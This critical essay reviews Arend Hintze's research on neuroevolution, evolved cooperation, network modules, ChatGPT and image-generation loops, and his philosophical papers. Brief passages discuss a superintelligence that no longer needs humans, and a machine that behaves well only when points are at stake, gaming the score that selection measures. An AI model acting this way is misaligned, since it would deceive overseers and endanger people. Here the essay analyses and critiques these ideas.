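He worries less about his own method, neuroevolution, which produces artificial brains by mutation and selection. Each generation gets better at handling the errors of earlier ones, so researchers have a better chance of finding and removing faults in simulation before a machine enters the real world. This is a sensible argument for testing, but a simulation can expose only the faults that its simulated conditions trigger. Evolution also builds systems that nobody designed or fully understands, which is what he objects to in conventional AI. Researchers can take a small Markov Brain apart to see how it works, but it would be much harder to do that with the human-level intelligence he hopes to evolve.

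Hintze's second heading is misuse, and he concedes that neuroevolution offers no protection against it. He calls misuse a moral question rather than a scientific one, and says that his duty as a scientist is to report what he finds, whether he likes it or not. He gives no example of misuse. The duty he describes also doesn't cover a scientist's decisions about what to build. He seems to recognise this, since he adds that being a scientist "doesn't absolve me of my humanity".

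Hintze writes as a citizen when he turns to his third fear, that society has the wrong priorities. He argues that machines could replace taxi drivers, pilots, doctors and eventually researchers like him, and that under current arrangements their owners would get richer while everyone else got poorer. He says this is a political problem that his research will not change, and readers can judge his argument without knowing anything about evolved brains.

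The fourth fear is that a superintelligence, a machine more capable than any human, will no longer need people. Hintze asks why it should keep them around. He would plead for himself that he is a good person and might even have helped create the machine. He would also argue that diversity has value and that the universe is so large that humanity's existence hardly matters. He finds it harder to defend the species as a whole, given its wars, its pollution and its unequal distribution of food and medicine. He thinks people have 50 to 250 years to find a better answer, but does not explain the estimate.

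His plea assumes that the machine would care whether people deserve to live, but whether it cares depends on how its makers built it. His proposal earlier in the essay to evolve kind machines is therefore more useful. The cybersecurity news site SecureWorld (2019) omitted that proposal from its summary of the four fears.

### Could selection make machines kind?

Hintze reasons that human trustworthiness and altruism probably evolved, so researchers could set up virtual worlds that favor machines showing "kindness, honesty and empathy". He offers this as a distant possibility that "might" work. The premise is reasonable, and unlike in natural evolution, researchers can choose the conditions under which their machines evolve.

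His own experiments show how much those conditions matter. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, put 1,024 players of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, where each played its eight neighbours at every step. The players' probabilities of cooperating could mutate, and a fixed share of the players died at each step and made way for the offspring of others. When mutations and deaths were rare, cooperation evolved. This was the average strategy:

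| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 98.9% |
| The player cooperated, its opponent defected | 23.4% |
| The player defected, its opponent cooperated | 31.8% |
| Both defected | 44.8% |

When mutations or deaths were frequent, the same game produced defectors. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain that cooperation is a risk worth taking only if players can predict what their opponents will do. Frequent deaths shorten the time players interact with each other, and frequent mutations make even relatives unpredictable. When the researchers changed the mutation rate partway through a run, the population switched from defection to cooperation, and it switched back when they reversed the change. Players that remembered the last two rounds instead of one kept cooperating at higher mutation rates.

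This partly supports Hintze's hope, since it shows that a researcher can bring about cooperation by choosing the right world. But the third row of the table is a reason for caution, because a player that had just cheated a cooperator usually cheated again, which let it exploit opponents that did not retaliate. Cooperation evolved because it benefited the players, and a superintelligence that did not need people would have little to gain from cooperating with them.

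Hintze had found something similar two months before his first essay. In *The Evolution of Generosity in the Ultimatum Game*, Hintze and Hertwig (2016) studied a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. They evolved populations of 100 players, with 200 runs for each condition. Players that could not recognise their kin evolved to offer almost nothing and accept almost anything. Players that could recognise kin did the same with relatives, but they offered strangers about 40% and demanded about 60% for themselves.

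This strategy drives a hard bargain, although Hintze and Hertwig call it generous because it offers more than the minimum. Against an opponent that accepts 40% and offers 60%, it takes the larger share in both roles. When two players with the strategy meet as strangers, each rejects the other's offer and both get nothing. The strategy does resemble how people play, which is what the study set out to explain.

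Hintze could avoid relying on self-interest by rewarding kindness directly, but he would then have to measure it, and selection improves whatever the score measures. In *Teaching machines to teach themselves*, a February essay for The Conversation, Hintze (2018) describes this difficulty in a simpler setting. His group evolved Markov Brains to get through mazes with four buttons, whose functions changed from one maze to the next. If the maze and the buttons had stayed the same, the brains would have evolved to press a fixed sequence without looking. Even with changing buttons, a brain that knew only one or two arrangements could have scored well by solving a few mazes very fast. So the group selected the brains that did best across all the mazes, and these evolved to watch what each button did and adjust.

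The group could rule out these shortcuts because they could easily see whether a brain had got through a maze. Kindness is much harder to check, since a machine that behaves well only in situations where it earns points would get the same score as one that always behaves well. Varying the situations would help, as varying the mazes did, but researchers would have to think of the situations that matter. Hintze also hopes the method will yield "more obedient servants or trustworthy companions", but these are different goals, because an obedient machine will also carry out a cruel order.

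### A Nobel Prize for evolution

In October 2018 Frances Arnold, George Smith and Gregory Winter won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on directed evolution, in which researchers use mutation and selection to improve proteins. Hintze responded in The Conversation with his fourth essay, *Evolution is at work in computers as well as life sciences*. Michigan State's news site published it on 16 October, and Route Fifty, a site for people in state and local government, also ran it. In the essay, Hintze admits to some vanity about the prize because one of the winners had written papers with a scholar he had worked with. He presumably means Arnold and Adami.

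His example is breeding safer drivers for virtual cars. The parallel is fair because in both cases someone chooses a goal, makes variants, tests them and breeds from the best. The Santa Fe Institute, among others, made the same connection in *Research brief evolutionary computation vs biological evolution*. Computer scientists had already been using genetic algorithms for decades before the prize.

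Hintze goes further and says that the award "indirectly justifies" his own approach, but it does so only partly. Directed evolution works well because chemists can measure how active an enzyme is, and nobody has an equally simple test for general intelligence. He also praises evolution as open-ended, but in directed evolution the chemist picks the goal in advance. The prize is good evidence that selection can improve something with a measurable function, such as safe driving, but it provides little evidence about whether selection will produce a mind.

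Hintze also writes in the essay that neural networks, the competing approach, can match only the activity of a clump of brain cells smaller than a sugar cube. He gives no rule for converting artificial neurons into living ones, so the comparison is hard to update. It was also a poor guide to what such networks would be able to do, because by late 2026 trained networks could do far more than their size in 2018 suggested. The Kempner Institute at Harvard, in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, credits machine learning with systems that translate languages, write computer code and recognise images with superhuman accuracy. The institute's researchers have also been evolving agents in large virtual worlds, much as Hintze recommended, and the notable achievements there are behaviours such as travelling long distances to gather resources.

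## Dalarna University: new post, new questions about AI

Hintze probably moved to Sweden in 2019 or 2020. Dalarna University's welcome notice is undated, but it also introduced Yves Rybarczyk, who had worked in Portugal until 2015 and then in Ecuador for four years. The notice credits Hintze with 14 years of work on cognitive systems, which would mean he began that work in about 2005 or 2006, around the time he stopped working with worms.

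In the notice, he says he likes "the applied aspect" of the new job and teaching through real-world problems, where people can see the difference they are making. Research aside, he thinks mentoring is "the coolest aspect of being a professor". He does not explain why he left Michigan.

Microdata analysis covers a wide range of subjects. Dalarna University's *Experts in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page for journalists, lists a professor of the discipline who works on transport and logistics and answers questions about algorithmic pricing. A colleague models energy use, and Rybarczyk predicts air quality. They share methods more than topics, which leaves room for someone who evolves artificial brains. Dalarna University's *Computing* describes a department that applies data analysis and AI to energy, industry, health care, transport and regional development, and also does some fundamental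 research. Hintze likes applied problems, but his best-documented work since the move is fundamental research.

### Finding the working parts of a network

Hintze kept his affiliation with the BEACON Center and continued to work with Adami. In 2008 they had looked for modules in artificial cells, and *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) looks for modules in networks trained on data. The paper acknowledges computing time from a Swedish centre under a project number from 2020, which fits the likely date of Hintze's move.

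A neural network that has learned one task often loses it when it learns another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Modules may matter here because if each task had its own group of nodes, new training might leave the old group unchanged. Hintze and Adami expect backpropagation, the usual training method, to work against this separation because it adjusts all the connections to fit the task. They write that neuroevolution seems to produce modules automatically.

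They needed a way to find out which nodes do which job. Their test case was a network that reads handwritten digits. With H again standing for uncertainty in bits, the information that its answers contain about the digits is

I = H(digit) + H(answer) − H(digit and answer together)

If the ten digits are equally common, H(digit) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. In a perfect network the answer always matches the digit, so all three terms are 3.32 bits and I is 3.32 bits. If the network guesses at random, there are 100 equally likely pairs of digit and answer, so the last term is 6.64 bits and I is 0.

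All this information has to pass through the hidden nodes between input and output. Hintze and Adami define the relay information of a group of hidden nodes as the part that passes through that group and not the others. They can calculate it for each digit separately, which shows where the network handles 3s or 7s.

Twenty hidden nodes form 1,048,575 possible groups, and testing them all took about 24 hours on a desktop computer, so Hintze and Adami used a shortcut. Their program starts with all 20 nodes, drops the one whose removal loses the least information, and repeats this until one is left. That takes 210 calculations and about 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of all groups carried more information than the ones the shortcut found. The shortcut can go wrong when two groups carry the same information, because dropping a node from either then appears to lose nothing.

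To check the method, the researchers built a network whose modules they already knew. They trained ten small networks with two hidden nodes each, one network per digit, and joined them into a single network with 20 hidden nodes. They also trained an ordinary network of the same size on all ten digits at once. Both learned from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images.

In the assembled network, the method identified the correct pair of nodes for every digit. In the ordinary one, information about each digit was scattered over many nodes, and much of it was redundant. Hintze and Adami then disabled groups of nodes by setting them to zero, much as Hintze had once deleted gates from Markov Brains. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the resulting damage in the assembled network, compared with at least 45% in the ordinary one.

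So the method finds modules where they exist, and this ordinary network had no meaningful ones. The experiment does not test the more interesting claim about neuroevolution, because neither network had evolved. The shortcut is also slow for large networks. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, and Hintze and Adami estimate that it could handle 1,000 nodes in 24 hours. By the same rule, a million nodes would take about 2,400 years, so using it on a large language model would require a much faster search.

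### Asking ChatGPT about itself

A month later, in *ChatGPT believes it is conscious*, Hintze (2023) turned to a system far too large for this kind of analysis. In the Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. ChatGPT consistently avoided passing, so Hintze asked it to apply the test to itself, and it concluded that it passed. He considered whether there are distinct types of consciousness, in which case the test might work only when judge and subject are of the same type.

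The title claims too much. ChatGPT learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal about minds and machines, so it could produce this verdict whether or not it had any experiences. The Turing test measures skill at conversation, which a machine could have without being conscious. Hintze's block-catching study gives a reason to distinguish performance from consciousness, since some of its animats played perfectly with a Φ of 0, which means no consciousness under integrated information theory.

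The preprint marks a change in what he was willing to consider. In 2016 he had treated self-aware machines as a matter for the future, but by March 2023 he was asking whether one might already be available to the public.

### Two AI systems in a loop

Like ChatGPT, the models in the next experiment described here were built by others. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two trained models and let them run without human help. The study was published in the journal *Patterns* on 19 December 2025.

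The loop works like a game of telephone with pictures. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL makes a picture from a text. Another model, LLaVA, then describes the picture in at most 50 words, and that description becomes the text for the next picture. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

The researchers wanted the starting texts to differ from one another as much as possible. A language model wrote 100 one-sentence scenes, and a program tried over 2,000 steps to replace the least unusual ones with altered versions of others. This is close to a genetic algorithm, except that the score rewards difference instead of performance. The researchers ran all 100 scenes at seven "temperatures", settings that control how randomly LLaVA chooses words, for a total of 700 runs.

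One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal. The early pictures showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious room decorated in red.

To measure such changes, the researchers converted each text into a list of 384 numbers and calculated how much the lists differed in direction. On this scale, 0 means the same direction and 1 means no similarity. The final texts were about 0.85 from the starting ones at low temperatures and nearly 0.87 at high ones. Some of this distance was unavoidable because the starting scenes included things no picture can show, such as a plan that will seem impossible to achieve. The researchers left the initial image out of their analysis for a similar reason. After about 20 rounds,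 the change from one round to the next levelled off at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

The runs ended on common themes. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final texts into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, rustic buildings, and food and domestic scenes. They call the result "visual elevator music".

The number 12 depends partly on the researchers' judgement. The sorting method divides texts into as many groups as the researcher requests, and they chose 12 because adding more improved the fit only a little. When they analysed each temperature separately, they needed 14 to 20 groups. Three of the 12 groups consist of formal, pompous or palatial rooms, which another researcher might have merged, while a single group contains both landscapes and animals. The pictures themselves are more convincing evidence of repetition.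 Among the 100 final images at one temperature, the same bridge, lonely tree and room with three tall windows appear repeatedly.

Hintze and colleagues also tried every combination of four image generators and four describers, running each combination 40 times. All the combinations ended in clusters of similar pictures, though the clusters varied somewhat. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed per round, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. Most of the rest was variation between runs of the same pair. All the models were open and lagged well behind the best systems by the time the study appeared, so newer models may behave differently.

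A few runs went on for 1,000 rounds. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), most had settled on a motif by about round 100, but a few jumped to another after several hundred more rounds. Hintze did not know whether all of them would eventually settle on the same motif.

Artists had seen similar behaviour before. *Visual dialogues* (2023), an interactive installation presented at a conference in Weimar, started the same kind of loop from a visitor's drawing, and its makers watched the networks slowly drift. The loop in the artist Leon-Etienne Kühr's *Patterns that Connect* often converged on "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink". Hintze and colleagues added hundreds of controlled runs and measurements.

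Hintze and colleagues attribute the loops' convergence sometimes to the architecture of the models and sometimes to their training data, which may contain too many stock photographs and tourist pictures. They did not vary the training data, so their experiment cannot separate the two. A third possible cause is their instruction to LLaVA to describe every picture "in vivid, artistic terms". Following it 100 times in a row may well add storms and dramatic light. Kühr's bathrooms, by contrast, are neither vivid nor artistic. Loops of this kind probably converge in general, with motifs that depend on the models and on what people ask of them.

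### What the loop says about culture

Hintze and colleagues compare their loops with experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people reproduce stories and pictures from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The content drifted towards what the participants already expected. In later experiments, chains of learners passed on mathematical relationships and turned them into simple rising lines, whatever the original relationship was. Hintze and colleagues suggest that their loops could similarly reveal the biases in a model's training data.

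They then compare the lighthouses and cathedrals with motifs that recur across human cultures, such as flood myths and the story of Little Red Riding Hood, which they say evolved independently on three continents. This part of the argument is weak. The work they cite for the story, by Tehrani (2013), reconstructs its family tree, and stories that share an ancestor or spread from one culture to another are not independent.

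They worry that widespread use of such loops could make visual culture more uniform. They recommend keeping people involved, citing experiments in which people communicating through drawings stayed more inventive when they could respond to one another. That is sensible advice, but few people make pictures by running a loop 100 times and keeping only the last image. The study does not measure what happens when a person picks a favourite after two or three rounds, which is closer to how people use image generators.

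The experiment is also a poor test of creativity, although Hintze and colleagues present their results as sobering for the field. The models had to describe a picture and draw it again, so a loop that did this perfectly would have produced the same picture 100 times. The set-up did not reward originality. In Hintze's own terms it was not evolution either, because it had inheritance and variation but no selection. The researchers propose rewarding novelty, as they did when they chose their starting texts. Adding such a reward to the loop would show much more about whether these models can be original.

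The result fits better with his 2017 warning about components that engineers understand individually but not in combination. Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA each worked roughly as their makers intended, but when they were used together, the subject changed from a prime minister to a red room.

### Copyright, consent and the self

Hintze has also written several philosophical papers. His profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists four without a date or journal. These are probably unpublished manuscripts, since the profile gives both details for his 2014 study of animats.

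The paper with the most practical consequences is about copyright. Hintze designed and trained an image generator without using any copyrighted material, ran it himself, and used its pictures as figures in the paper. He argues that current law is inconsistent, because the same picture from the same process qualifies for copyright as a figure in a scientific paper but not as the output of an AI. Training the model himself was clever because it prevents critics from replying that the pictures copy other artists' work, and it makes his own contribution as large as possible.

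US law, at least, offers a possible answer, because it can protect a whole work without protecting every part of it. In 2023 the US Copyright Office protected the text of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which were made with the image generator Midjourney. By that reasoning, Hintze's article would have copyright and the pictures in it might not, without contradiction. His example still raises a fair question about how much human work is enough. Although neither draws the picture, someone who designs and trains a generator has done far more than someone who types a sentence into one.

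Another paper deals with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. While philosophers usually ask whether diverting it is right, Hintze asks whether the person at the switch has agreed to take part. Research ethics requires informed consent and the right to withdraw, and that person has neither.

This is a good point about experiments that put people under real pressure to choose, though it is less helpful with the original puzzle. A student who dislikes the question can decline to answer it, but a person at the switch cannot withdraw, because walking away leaves the five to die. They may have every right to resent the situation, but they still have to decide what to do.

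The paper on the self is closest to Hintze's earlier research. He examines how information theory, category theory, set theory and arguments about self-reference each formalise "self", and finds that the result is often trivial or needs something extra to work. For example, replacing the answer with the digit itself in the formula from the digit experiment gives H + H − H, so the information the digit carries about itself is just H, its original uncertainty. Set theory has a different problem, because its standard version does not allow a set to contain itself.

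If Hintze is right, self-aware machines will be harder to define than his 2016 essay suggested, though not necessarily harder to build. A robot can keep a rough model of its body and position that is useful because it is incomplete, without containing a perfect copy of itself.

The fourth paper concerns sentences such as "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Following the logicians Stephen Kleene and Saul Kripke, Hintze gives such sentences a third truth value, which he calls g. Any solution of this kind has to deal with a stronger version, "This sentence is either false or g." If its value is g, what it states is correct, so it seems to be true.

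### Regulation and society

Dalarna University now lists Hintze as an expert for the press on artificial intelligence, evolution, evolutionary game theory and information theory. It says he is investigating the future role of AI, how people should regulate it and how it will transform society. In 2017, by contrast, he treated AI's effects on jobs and wealth as outside his research.

His views on what the rules should be are less clear. The copyright paper identifies what he sees as a contradiction in the law, and the image study calls for people to stay involved in creative work, but neither takes a position on how governments should regulate powerful AI. His scientific aim has changed much less. According to the university, he still wants to find out how human intelligence evolved and to use genetic algorithms to give machines the same abilities.
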